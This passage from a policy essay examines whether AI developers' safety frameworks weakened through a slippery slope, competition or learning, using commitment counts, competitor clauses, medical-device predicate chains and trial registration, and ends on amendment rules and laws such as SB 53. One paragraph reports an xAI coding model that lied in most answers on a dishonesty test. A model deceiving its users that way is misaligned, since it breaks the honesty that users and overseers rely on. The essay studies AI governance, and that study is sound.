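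Nine of the thirteen revisions weakened between 22% and 81% of the earlier commitments, and the other four weakened 15% or less. If developers had loosened their frameworks mainly through steps too small to provoke anyone, we would expect many minor revisions instead. The steps also did not grow steadily, as they might have if each one had made the next easier. Google DeepMind's second step was much smaller than its first, and xAI alternated between weakening almost nothing and weakening close to half of its framework. Anthropic's second rewrite went further than its first, but the revision after it was small.

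### What the count leaves out

Zhu's count gives every commitment the same weight, so Microsoft's switch to less frequent reviews of its framework counts as much as the end of Anthropic's general promise to pause. A small revision can therefore matter more than its count suggests, as Anthropic's footnote on insiders in version 2.2 did.

Zhu also did not trace most of the small revisions. Five of the six untraced ones are Anthropic's (versions 2.1, 2.2, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4). If each of these weakened four commitments, as version 3.1 did, Anthropic's two rewrites would still account for 103 of its 127 weakenings, or 81%. To match the rewrites, Anthropic's six small revisions, including version 3.1, would have to weaken an average of about 17 commitments each. That seems unlikely, since the redline for version 3.1 contains only 15 edits. But the untraced revisions did change important rules. Anthropic's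 *Risk Report* (2026) lists the policy changes since the previous report under five headings, two of which are new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Most developers have revised their policies too few times to show a slippery slope. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver have each published two versions, so nobody can tell whether their first revision made a second one easier.

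The size of a step also depends on how often a company publishes. Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy weakened about three commitments for each month since version 3.0, and the company's first rewrite weakened nearly four a month. Staff could also loosen a policy gradually in internal drafts and then publish the result all at once. But the public can react only to what a company publishes, and it mostly saw large changes, so gradualness is a poor explanation for any lack of protest.

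### Did Anthropic simply change its mind?

There is good evidence that version 3.0 was a deliberate reversal. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on it, wrote in a personal capacity that he had pushed for the change for about a year and took significant responsibility for it. He had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began arguing for the new version the next month.

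Karnofsky thought the old policy implied safeguards for future models that Anthropic could not build in time. Protecting a model's weights against state-backed attackers might have required pausing for years, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would need such protection within two years. He did not think a pause by one company would help if others continued, and he thought it might even make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals. He also preferred to change the policy early and on principle, because abandoning it at the last moment would have suggested to other companies that they could drop any commitment that became inconvenient.

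Anthropic's two small revisions in spring 2025 probably didn't lead to the rewrite, because Karnofsky was already arguing for it a month before the first (version 2.1) and three months before the second (version 2.2). He also described the process as long and laborious, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that earlier revisions had made the rewrite easy.

His account is limited evidence because he led a controversial change, which gives him reason to present it as carefully considered, and because he describes only one company. A deliberate decision can also be the last step of a slippery slope if earlier changes made colleagues more willing to agree to it. Version 2.0 appeared four months before he began his campaign, so it could have had that effect.

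### How competition entered the frameworks

Writing for The Midas Project, Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that competition is the underlying cause. A company that slows down loses ground to rivals that do not, Gallagher argues, so the pressure to weaken commitments grows with the money at stake. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht similarly predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard their scaling policies once these became inconvenient. They thought the investors and computing suppliers behind expensive training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, later told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

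OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all added competitor clauses to their frameworks. These clauses let a developer relax its safeguards, or judge its own risk differently, because of what rivals do. Google DeepMind added its clause in version 3.0, and the table follows the current wording in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
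| Clause added | April 2025 | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| When it applies | A rival has a model with High or Critical abilities but no comparable safeguards | Similar models have few protections, or no better security | Anthropic argues that rivals' systems pose unavoidable risks anyway |
| What the company may do | Lower the safeguards it requires for that type of risk | Treat its own release as adding little risk, or accept security below its recommended level | Justify going ahead partly by how little its models add to the risk |
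| Lower limit | Must stay more protective than the rival | For security, matching similar models can be enough | Its existing ASL-3 protections |
| What it must disclose | That it is making the change, with evidence that it is still more protective | Nothing under the clause itself | A comparison with rivals in its Risk Report, if industry-wide risk is high |

OpenAI's clause has the strictest conditions. According to the company's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the rival lacks comparable safeguards and judge that its own change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the new framework came out, so observers did notice this loosening.

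Under another, less noticed passage in OpenAI's framework, an internal committee considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" for every release that might need safeguards. The committee looks at rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and at public information about their safeguards. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker protection because of a rival's release without formally lowering its requirements or meeting the clause's conditions. It does promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal if this happened.

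Google DeepMind's clause is easier to use because matching others can be enough. The framework already includes the argument that if other models are similarly capable and have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy also has a clause that could raise standards. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It will not necessarily delay a model to do so. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems.

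### How one company's loosening could license another's

Suppose three companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only 60%. If one of the three had OpenAI's clause, it could lower its requirement, as long as it stayed above 60%. Another, with Google DeepMind's clause, could decide that its release added little risk, since anyone planning an attack could use the fourth company's model instead. The third, with Anthropic's clause, could make the same argument in its Risk Report. All three could then move towards 60% without anyone having concluded that 60% was safe.

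On paper, standards could fall to the level of the least careful company, but no further unless that company loosened its own again. OpenAI's clause requires it to stay ahead of the weakest rival, and a company that only matches the weakest rival has no justification for going lower.

In practice, companies could keep lowering their standards by mistake. They keep the details of their security secret, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information about its competitors. If each company tried to match its rivals but underestimated their protection by a tenth, a standard of 95 would fall to about 86 after one round and 77 after two.

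Small increases in risk could also add up. If five companies each made a change that raised the world's total risk by 2%, each could honestly call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the risk by about 10%. Each company would also compare its change with a total that the others had already raised. This would be a slippery slope in which companies judge their changes against their rivals' conduct instead of their own previous policies.

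### Did the companies follow one another?

The three clauses appeared about five months apart, which is consistent with each company finding it easier to add one after another had done so. But the idea predates all three. When METR proposed scaling policies in 2023, it suggested letting a developer continue scaling if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried every other way of preventing them. METR's version would require the developer to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

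Karnofsky was also pushing for version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2025, two months before OpenAI published its clause. That same month, Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem", because one company's protections do much less good if others do not adopt them. It argued that companies should raise their standards together, but a year later Anthropic used the same idea to explain why it could not commit to its own recommendations unilaterally. The companies were probably responding to the same pressure with an argument they all knew, although OpenAI's example may have made it easier for the others to loosen their policies.

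Other labs' revisions after Anthropic's rewrite also do not look like a chain reaction. Within eight weeks, Meta and Google DeepMind each published a new version that strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened, though they may have had too little time to respond to Anthropic. xAI weakened half of its commitments that June, but it gave no reason, so nobody can tell whether Anthropic's decision influenced it.

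Anthropic later acted more cautiously, although its policy had loosened. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's essay announcing the pause, has a section on the "voluntary actions" Anthropic has taken towards the principles he wants in law. Two days after the pause, version 3.4 was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page.

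This pause is evidence against the simple story that competition or a slippery slope pushes a company steadily towards less caution. But it is narrower than the 2023 promise, which covered training as well as release. Because Anthropic paused voluntarily, it may also be able to end the pause without breaking or revising its policy.

### Did Anthropic learn that its rules did not work?

Anthropic's best evidence that it learned something is that its capability thresholds proved ambiguous. The old policy assumed that tests would show when a model had become dangerous. In May 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after further work, including a large randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He had once expected a clear threshold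 that would justify both stronger safeguards and an urgent public warning, but found a wide grey area instead.

The ambiguity mattered because crossing a higher threshold could have forced a pause. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that models had not crossed such a threshold, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. Gallagher treats this pressure as evidence that competition undermines voluntary commitments, while Karnofsky treats it as a flaw in the policy's design. Both could be right, since a pause would harm the company so much partly because its rivals would continue.

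Anthropic does refer to particular experiences in its reasons, as one would expect if it had learned from them. Karnofsky also credits the old policy with making the company put much more work into resisting jailbreaks than it otherwise would have, because the goal was demanding but achievable. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to set more goals of this kind.

But ambiguity is not in itself a reason to loosen a rule, because a company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold could act as though it had, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3. In version 3.0, Anthropic instead removed the general duty to pause. It weakened 56 existing commitments, strengthened four, and added 26 new ones. Learning explains why Anthropic wanted to change the policy, but competition better explains why it mostly loosened the policy.

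In the policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem among developers. Karnofsky, however, wrote that the change was mainly about correcting design flaws, and that he does not think of the race to build powerful AI as a coordination problem.

The footnote in version 2.2 is a smaller example of the same mixture. According to Karnofsky, people disagreed about what ASL-3 security was supposed to achieve. Some thought it had to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without some of its new controls. The revision clarified the rule by adopting the lower standard, the one Anthropic could meet.

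### The best remaining case for a slippery slope

The history of Anthropic's pause commitment comes closest to a slippery slope. Anthropic softened the commitment in version 2.0, when it began to allow interim measures, and removed it in version 3.0. Zhu classed the softening as silent and the removal as announced.

Readers of version 2.0 had little reason to suspect that the commitment had changed, because the changelog and the opening summary of Anthropic's new policy both presented it as intact. One reader's post about the revision, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, began by quoting the company's assurance. At least one commenter noticed the weaker approval process for interim measures, but version 3.0 drew much more criticism.

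By Volokh's definition, this was a slippery slope only if the first change made the second more likely. That is plausible, because after version 2.0 Anthropic's staff were already working under a policy that allowed alternatives to a pause. Removing the general commitment was a smaller change from that policy than it would have been from the 2023 text.

The reaction to version 3.0 suggests that the softening in version 2.0 had not changed what readers expected. Mowshowitz and other critics still held Anthropic to its original promise. Karnofsky was frustrated that people treated the policy as binding the company to pause, a view they would probably have dropped if version 2.0 had lowered their expectations. Many readers seem to have missed the softening rather than accepted it. This supports the idea that observers overlook some changes, but not the idea that they judge each version against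 the one before it.

A second part of the case is that details got lost in the large rewrites. Based on Zhu's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic did not clearly announce about 83 of the 133 weakenings (62%) in the three largest revisions. For example, Anthropic's post about version 3.0 gave the new schedule for Risk Reports but did not mention that the company had dropped its rule to test models after a fourfold rise in effective compute. People arguing about the pause may have had little attention left for such details.

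This is almost the reverse of the usual slippery slope, because small changes escaped notice by arriving alongside a large one. Köbis's bribery experiments suggest that a company might prefer to work this way. But changes published on the same day cannot have led to one another through public acceptance. They would form part of a slippery slope only if they made a later loosening easier, for instance because the drafters of the next version started from the weaker text and nobody remembered the stronger one.

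xAI's limit on dishonesty suggests a different route, from a breach to a revision. A week after the limit first appeared in August 2025, xAI released a coding model that lied in 71.9% of its answers on the MASK test, according to Gallagher, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Breaking the rule without serious consequences may have made it easier to remove the following June. But xAI kept the limit in its December version, after the breach, and may later have decided that MASK was a poor measure of catastrophic risk.

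Publishing explanations for policy changes may also slow a slide. Karnofsky recalled that when colleagues wanted to change Anthropic's jailbreak protections, people often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report. In that case, the record of an earlier decision made it harder to loosen the protections later.

### What evidence would separate the explanations?

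Drafting records would help most in deciding between these explanations. If the people who wrote version 3.0 cited the interim measures in version 2.0 as a precedent, that would be direct evidence of a slippery slope. References to particular test results would support the learning explanation, and references to a rival's release would support the competition explanation. Drafts from 2024 could also show whether anyone at Anthropic realised that version 2.0 weakened the promise to pause. If nobody did, the company cannot have been deliberately testing how much loosening the public would accept.

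The timing of rivals' moves could help show whether competition is the main cause, without access to internal documents. If it is, companies should loosen their rules soon after a rival does, especially for the same type of risk. If OpenAI ever used its clause, there would be a dated public record, because the clause requires an acknowledgement and evidence about the rival's safeguards.

Seeing what companies do when competitive pressure eases would be even more informative. If a new law required every frontier developer to pause when its safeguards were not ready, a company that had weakened its commitments only because of its rivals would have little reason to keep them weak. If the weaker wording stayed because people had come to regard it as normal, a slippery slope would be a better explanation. Karnofsky has said that a future version of Anthropic's commitments on competitors might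 become stricter, so it may eventually be possible to test this.

Some of the missing evidence is already public. Anthropic has published redlines for four of its five untraced revisions and a list of changes for the other. Someone could trace those revisions in the same way as version 3.1 to see whether the small steps mostly loosened the policy too.

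## Would a baseline fixed in advance stop stepwise loosening?

Comparing each new version of a policy with the first would make gradual loosening much easier to see, but would not by itself stop a developer from loosening the policy. In medicine, American regulators judge many new devices by comparing them with earlier ones, and small differences have built up over long chains of comparisons. Clinical researchers do fix a baseline by registering in advance what they will measure, yet many report something else.

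### Two ways to check the same numbers

The estimates that Gino and Bazerman showed their gradual group illustrate the difference, and the arithmetic holds even though the experiment failed to replicate. Suppose two checkers each object to anything more than 10% too high. One compares each estimate with the previous estimate, and the other compares it with the true amount in the jar:

| Round | Estimate | True amount | Above previous estimate | Above true amount |
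|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.01 | $10.01 | – | 0% |
| 2 | $10.37 | $9.97 | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 | $10.84 | $10.04 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 4 | $11.21 | $10.01 | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| 7 | $12.44 | $10.04 | 3.7% | 23.9% |
| 11 | $14.02 | $10.02 | 3.2% | 39.9% |

The first checker never objects, because no estimate is more than 4.5% above the previous one. The second objects in round 4 and in every round after that. Making the first checker stricter helps little. With a limit of 4%, it would object in round 3, but if that estimate were kept anyway, it would accept all the later ones.

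The first checker also flags a large change only in the round when it happens. In the abrupt group, the estimate jumped from $9.99 to $14.02 in round 11, and both checkers would have flagged it. But in round 12, the first would have compared $14.01 with $14.02 and flagged nothing.

Gino and Bazerman asked participants to judge estimates against a fixed standard, the true amount in a jar, but participants had to guess that amount from a photograph. A fixed standard is much more useful if people can look it up. Anyone with a copy can look up the first version of a safety framework, but unlike the true amount in the jar, that version may be wrong.

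### Tracing a policy back to its first version

A fixed baseline is a reference version, chosen in advance, against which people compare every later version. For a safety framework, the procedure could be:

1. Choose the reference version before the next revision, and store a copy that the developer cannot alter.
2. List every commitment in it.
3. After each revision, find the passage that now covers the same subject, and record whether the commitment is unchanged, stronger, weaker, gone or in another document.
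4. Publish the total change since the reference version beside the change since the previous one.

Commitments that the developer adds later should go on the list when they first appear. Otherwise, the trace would not show any loosening of them. For example, Anthropic weakened its rule on internal review of its Risk Reports between versions 3.0 and 3.4. Comparing version 3.4 with version 1.0 would not reveal this change, because version 1.0 had no Risk Reports.

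Here is how the procedure would work for Anthropic's pause commitment:

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Since previous version | Since version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Pause training or delay deployment | – | – |
| 2.0 | Reduce the risk, with interim measures allowed | Weaker | Weaker |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | Same | No change | Weaker |
| 3.0 | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Weaker | Much weaker |
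| 3.1 | Also "strongly consider" pausing in other cases | Clarified | Much weaker |
| 3.2 to 3.4 | Same | No change | Much weaker |

The list of changes for version 3.4 has five items, none about pausing. A reader of the cumulative entry would see that the 2023 promise to pause covered any model whose required safeguards were not ready, not just the two situations in version 3.0.

Disagreements about the intermediate steps also affect the last column less. GovAI and Zhu disagree about whether version 2.0 weakened the pause commitment, but both would record a large weakening between versions 1.0 and 3.4.

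Zhu compared only consecutive versions, but GovAI looked beyond them for a few provisions, including the one that lets Anthropic relax its safeguards because of competitors. In 2023, this provision covered only an extreme emergency. The second version extended it to cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act. Anthropic had previously started with strong safeguards that it might lower if others were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts with weaker ones and promises more if others are careful or if it has a clear lead. A trace starting from version 3.0 would miss the predecessor of the February 2026 competitor clause, which a trace starting from version 2.2 would show.

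Zhu has released the framework texts and the coding of every traced commitment, so other researchers could produce a full cumulative trace. Adding up the existing counts would not be enough, because a commitment may weaken twice, or weaken and later recover. Version 2.0 weakened 47 of the 73 original commitments, and version 3.0 strengthened four of those it inherited. More than half of the 2023 commitments are therefore probably still weaker than they were, unless many of the 26 additions in version 3.0 restored earlier commitments.

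### Medical devices: comparison with the previous model

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and usually does not have to run a clinical trial. The FDA may have cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older device. These chains can go back to devices sold before 1976, when Congress created the system.

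Small differences between each device and its predicate can add up to a large one over a chain of devices, which researchers call predicate creep. *Left to Their Own Devices* describes a test the FDA cleared in 2008 to identify where a cancer began. Its predicate was software for diagnosing autoimmune disorders, and that software's predicate was a kit for detecting illegal drugs. All three used a computer to compare a sample with a database, but probably no one would accept a drug test as evidence that a cancer test works.

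The best-known failure is an artificial hip, the DePuy ASR XL, in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. About 13% of patients needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010.

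Comparing the ASR XL directly with the oldest hips in the chain would not have solved the problem. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) quotes Ardaugh and colleagues as saying that the chain ended in three hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients so often needed further surgery. Even an exact copy of the baseline would therefore have been a bad implant. In an Australian registry's comparison with patients who had conventional hips, the ASR XL's high failure rate was evident after nine months.

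The implant also combined features from different predicates, and no earlier device had all of them. A policy revision could create a similar problem if its changes each looked harmless but together removed two protections that were each a backup for the other. Checking commitments one at a time would miss this, so someone also has to read the new policy as a whole.

One failed hip isn't enough to tell how common such chains are, but *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. These meshes support weak tissue, for example after a hernia. A typical mesh had 33 ancestors, and its immediate predicates were about four and a half years old on average. Almost all the meshes in the network descended from six that were on the market before 1976.

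Manufacturers list only a device's immediate predicates, so finding a problem further back requires tracing the device's ancestry. Of the 74 new meshes with a known ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious design or material flaws. On average, the recalled mesh was three generations back.

The study is good evidence that comparing each device with the previous one can hide its history, but much weaker evidence that the new meshes were dangerous. A new mesh may not share its ancestor's flaw, and only three of the 400 ancestors had been recalled for such flaws. Still, the FDA abandoned the comparison for meshes used to treat pelvic organ prolapse. In 2014 it began moving them into the highest risk class, which requires manufacturers to apply for full approval.

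### Clinical trials: comparison with a registered plan

A clinical trial can measure dozens of outcomes, such as deaths, pain or days in hospital, and some may look favourable by chance. Researchers are therefore supposed to register the outcomes that matter before the trial starts. They may change these outcomes later, but CONSORT, a widely accepted set of reporting guidelines, requires them to disclose and explain the changes.

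Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether researchers did this. They examined all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, comparing each report with the protocol or registry entry from before the trial began:

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Main outcomes reported correctly | 74 of 97 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes reported correctly | 450 of 818 (55%) |
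| New outcomes added without disclosure | 365, or 5.4 per trial |
| Trials that needed a correction | 58 of 67 (87%) |
| Correction letters published | 23 of 58 (40%) |

In these figures, Goldacre and colleagues counted a change as correct if the researchers disclosed it. Undisclosed changes happened despite registration. The baseline may have prevented others, but the study had no unregistered trials for comparison, so it cannot show how many.

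The baseline did let outsiders find the changes, although checking each trial took one to seven hours. Getting the record corrected was harder. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, while *The Lancet* published most of those it received, after an average delay of 150 days. The *New England Journal* said that any interested reader could compare the documents. Developers could say the same about old versions of their policies, but few readers will spend hours comparing them. Someone has to be responsible for the comparison, and the developer or a regulator has to respond to it.

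The baseline also has to be a single, identifiable text. For one trial, Goldacre and colleagues found three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. Safety policies have a similar problem when a developer replaces a file without changing its version number, as Meta did, or splits its promises among several documents.

Registration is useful mainly because researchers choose the outcomes before they see the results. Likewise, a capability threshold is better evidence of what a developer considers dangerous if the developer sets it before learning which models will cross it. Changes made just before a threshold takes effect therefore deserve particular attention. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before it had to meet the new security standard, and the older text should have been the reference for judging whether it met that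 standard. Using the older text would make Anthropic's reasons for the change easier to evaluate, though it would not prove that the change was wrong.

### Other ways to limit drift

A fixed baseline could work alongside other rules that make loosening harder. Each of those rules has its own weaknesses.

A developer could state in advance what evidence would justify relaxing a commitment. For example, it might promise to test every three months unless two consecutive reviews found that longer intervals produced better tests. This would make it harder to invent a reason for relaxing the commitment after missing a deadline.

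But such conditions bind a developer only if it cannot avoid them by rewriting the policy. Anthropic used its general right to revise the policy to withdraw its general pause commitment, although the extreme emergency described in version 1.0 had not occurred. Conditions can also distort a developer's judgement. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had kept the pause commitment along with its exception for competitors, it would have had an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

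An expiry date can help when it applies to an exception, because the original rule returns unless someone renews the exception. Anthropic's interim measures, for instance, could have expired after 90 days unless the board approved them again. An expiry date on a safeguard has the opposite effect, since the policy loosens if no one acts.

A temporary exception without an end date can last for decades, as the FDA's 510(k) route for medical devices shows. Ardaugh and colleagues explain that Congress meant high-risk devices to go through full approval, but let some use the easier 510(k) route until the FDA either reclassified them or required full approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for finishing the job, but in December 2012 manufacturers of 19 types of high-risk device could still use the 510(k) route.

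An expiry date could fail if renewal became routine. NASA's 1985 restriction on shuttle launches similarly had little effect because the agency waived it for each flight. Each renewal should therefore require a comparison with the original rule as well as the last exception. Regular reviews are weaker than expiry dates because nothing lapses if a review makes no changes, and developers can make reviews less frequent, as Microsoft did.

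Reviewers could compare the original, previous and proposed wording side by side before approving a change. Harvard Magazine's *Making Organizations Moral* describes an experiment by Alexandra van Geen, Iris Bohnet and Max Bazerman that makes this seem promising. Supervisors favoured men for quantitative tasks and women for verbal ones when they judged job candidates one at a time, but relied on performance when they compared candidates side by side.

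The experiment concerned gender stereotypes in hiring, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewing policies. People may also agree to a weaker policy after seeing exactly how it differs from the original. But comparing the two versions side by side takes very little effort, and reviewers don't have to remember the older text.

A developer could promise that any replacement for a safeguard will protect at least as well as the original. The FDA applies a similar test to medical devices. According to *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, a manufacturer using the 510(k) route must show that its device is "at least as safe and effective" as the predicate, the earlier device to which it is compared.

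The choice of reference matters because no test is perfectly precise. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, and the developer's tests cannot detect a drop of less than three percentage points. If each replacement is two points worse than the last, ten replacements could lower the block rate to 75% without any of them failing a test against the previous filter. The second replacement would fail a test against the original filter, because it would be four points worse.

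In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic sets a fixed baseline by promising filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", which check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. This protects against drift better than comparing each new filter with the previous one. But Anthropic acknowledges that attackers adapt, so a filter as good as the original may protect people less well than the original did when it was new. To keep the same level of protection, Anthropic would have to improve both the filter and the attacks used to test it.

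### What if the first version was wrong?

Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023 with little experience of applying one, and some of its rules worked badly. The company could not reliably measure the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. It also replaced some placeholder tests of its models' autonomy with tests it considered better, then found that the policy was ambiguous and might have required an amendment first. Following the original text strictly could have meant keeping the worse tests, at least until the company amended the policy.

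The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected to Goldacre and colleagues on similar grounds, saying that planned outcomes could be wrong and that pre-specification was "not an altar at which to worship". They were right about the first point, but the reporting guidelines already allowed researchers to change an outcome as long as they said so.

A fixed baseline can also reward developers for vague promises. Suppose one developer weakens its promise of outside testing from "will" to "aim to", while another has always written that it "may" consult outside experts. Only the first would be recorded as weakening its policy, although it still promises more than the second. Developers that expect this comparison might keep their first drafts vague. A cumulative trace showing whether a policy has become weaker should therefore appear beside a score for how much the current text promises,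 such as the one Stelling and colleagues produced.

An amendment process could let a developer correct a bad rule while keeping the original as the baseline. The developer would publish the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the evidence, and a date for checking whether the reason still held. The new wording could then become the working standard, but the original would stay on record. Otherwise, each amendment would reset the baseline, and each version would again be compared only with the one before it.

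For Anthropic's move from testing every three months to every six, the trace would record the weaker requirement and the reason for it, which was to avoid rushed tests. Reviewers could later check whether the tests had improved. If they had not, Anthropic would have to find a better reason or return to three months. For the sixfold buffer, reviewers could check whether the science of evaluation had advanced enough to support a precise figure.

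Where possible, a developer should also change a threshold before it tests a model that might cross it. If new evidence requires an urgent change, the developer could publish the result under both the old and new thresholds, so that readers can see whether the amendment changed the outcome.

Goldacre and colleagues followed much the same principle in their own study. They added two outcomes that were not in their original plan, said so in the paper, and explained why. But disclosing a change does not make it a good one, and they did not judge whether other researchers' reasons for disclosed changes were valid. For safety policies, someone would have to judge the reasons, preferably someone who did not benefit from the looser rule.

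### An open reversal

A baseline does little to prevent a change that a developer makes deliberately and in public. Critics of version 3.0 did not need a record of cumulative changes to see that Anthropic had withdrawn its general pause commitment.

GovAI compares three choices that Anthropic had: keep the commitment and pause, keep it but use the exception for competitors, or withdraw it openly and add other measures. GovAI prefers the third because it considers honesty about a company's limits better than a promise the company will not keep. A fixed baseline could show how much Anthropic gave up, but not whether withdrawing the commitment openly was the best choice.

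The trace would have been more useful for the smaller promises that Anthropic dropped in the same rewrite, such as one Zhu identified, to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. A row marking that promise "removed" would have given critics a specific question to ask while the company was already explaining itself.

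## What do the labs' amendment rules and the law require of a revision?

Anthropic needs its board's approval to change its policy, and both California and the European Union require developers to explain their revisions. But a developer can meet these requirements without telling readers which commitments it has weakened, and none of the rules requires a comparison with a framework's first version.

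### Who can change a framework?

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. Under version 3.4, these changes must be "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust can advise against a revision, but this rule gives it no veto. It has more power over some narrower decisions, such as the choice of external reviewers for a Risk Report, but the board could apparently remove that power under the same rule after consulting the trust.

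OpenAI has set out an amendment procedure in its Frontier Governance Framework, the document it wrote to meet legal requirements:

| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes changes | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, five named officers or executive leadership |
| Who controls them | The board approves, after consulting the trust | The legal team runs the process, and two board-level bodies receive material updates "for oversight" |
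| When the public finds out | "prior to or on its effective date" | Within 30 days after a material update |
| What the company publishes | The new text and "the differences from the prior draft" | A changelog with "changes and justifications" |

Presenting an update to directors "for oversight" is a weaker check than asking for their approval. OpenAI says that under its main Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a team of internal safety leaders, recommends a model's safeguards and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Google DeepMind is harder to assess from outside because it replaced the names of its councils with an "appropriate governance function".

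Neither procedure in the table guarantees advance notice. Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, and OpenAI may publish one up to a month afterward. Anthropic did, however, tell its customers about the November 2026 changes to its usage policy five weeks ahead. Advance notice would probably help with safety frameworks too. After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its framework, readers pointed out two unclear passages, and Anthropic reworded them in version 3.1. With a comment period, it could have fixed them before version 3.0 took effect.

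Staff have ways to report breaches, but these are less useful against a revision, because following a weaker rule is not a breach once the company has properly approved it. Anthropic's employees can report "potential noncompliance with this policy", and at least one board member must receive any report about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct. OpenAI's employees can raise concerns about violations of the Preparedness Framework or about how the company implements it. Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns may matter more for revisions, since it covers any safety concern.

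About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check that the board approved a revision and that the changelog recorded it, but would not judge whether the company should have made the revision.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework and, within 30 days of any material modification, to publish the new text and a justification. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as Zhu describes it, signatories must assess their framework at least once a year, explain in a changelog how and why each update changed it, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

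SB 53 does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change requires an explanation, and others may disagree. Anthropic called the changes in version 3.1 of its policy "mostly clarificatory", while Zhu counted four weakened commitments and one added.

A more serious problem is that the duty may not cover the most important promises. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. But Anthropic's remaining pause commitments are in the voluntary policy, and OpenAI's rule on halting development is in the Preparedness Framework. Either company might be able to weaken these promises without publishing a justification.

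A regulator could reject that reading. OpenAI has written that its two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the legal document refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how the company governs deployment. Some changes also carry over between a lab's voluntary and legal documents. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy on 8 July 2026 and in the compliance framework 16 days later.

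The changelog for that compliance framework shows how little a justification can contain. In the July entry, Anthropic writes that it revised the threshold "to align with updates" to the voluntary policy, but not whether the threshold became easier or harder to cross. In March, it had revised the tiers in all four of the framework's risk categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't work out the direction of those changes because Anthropic has withdrawn the earlier texts.

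Legal minimums can also lead labs to weaken their voluntary promises. When Microsoft made its framework reviews less frequent, it said it was aligning "with regulatory obligations". The Code requires an assessment only once a year, and Microsoft seems to have treated that minimum as a reason to do less than it had promised.

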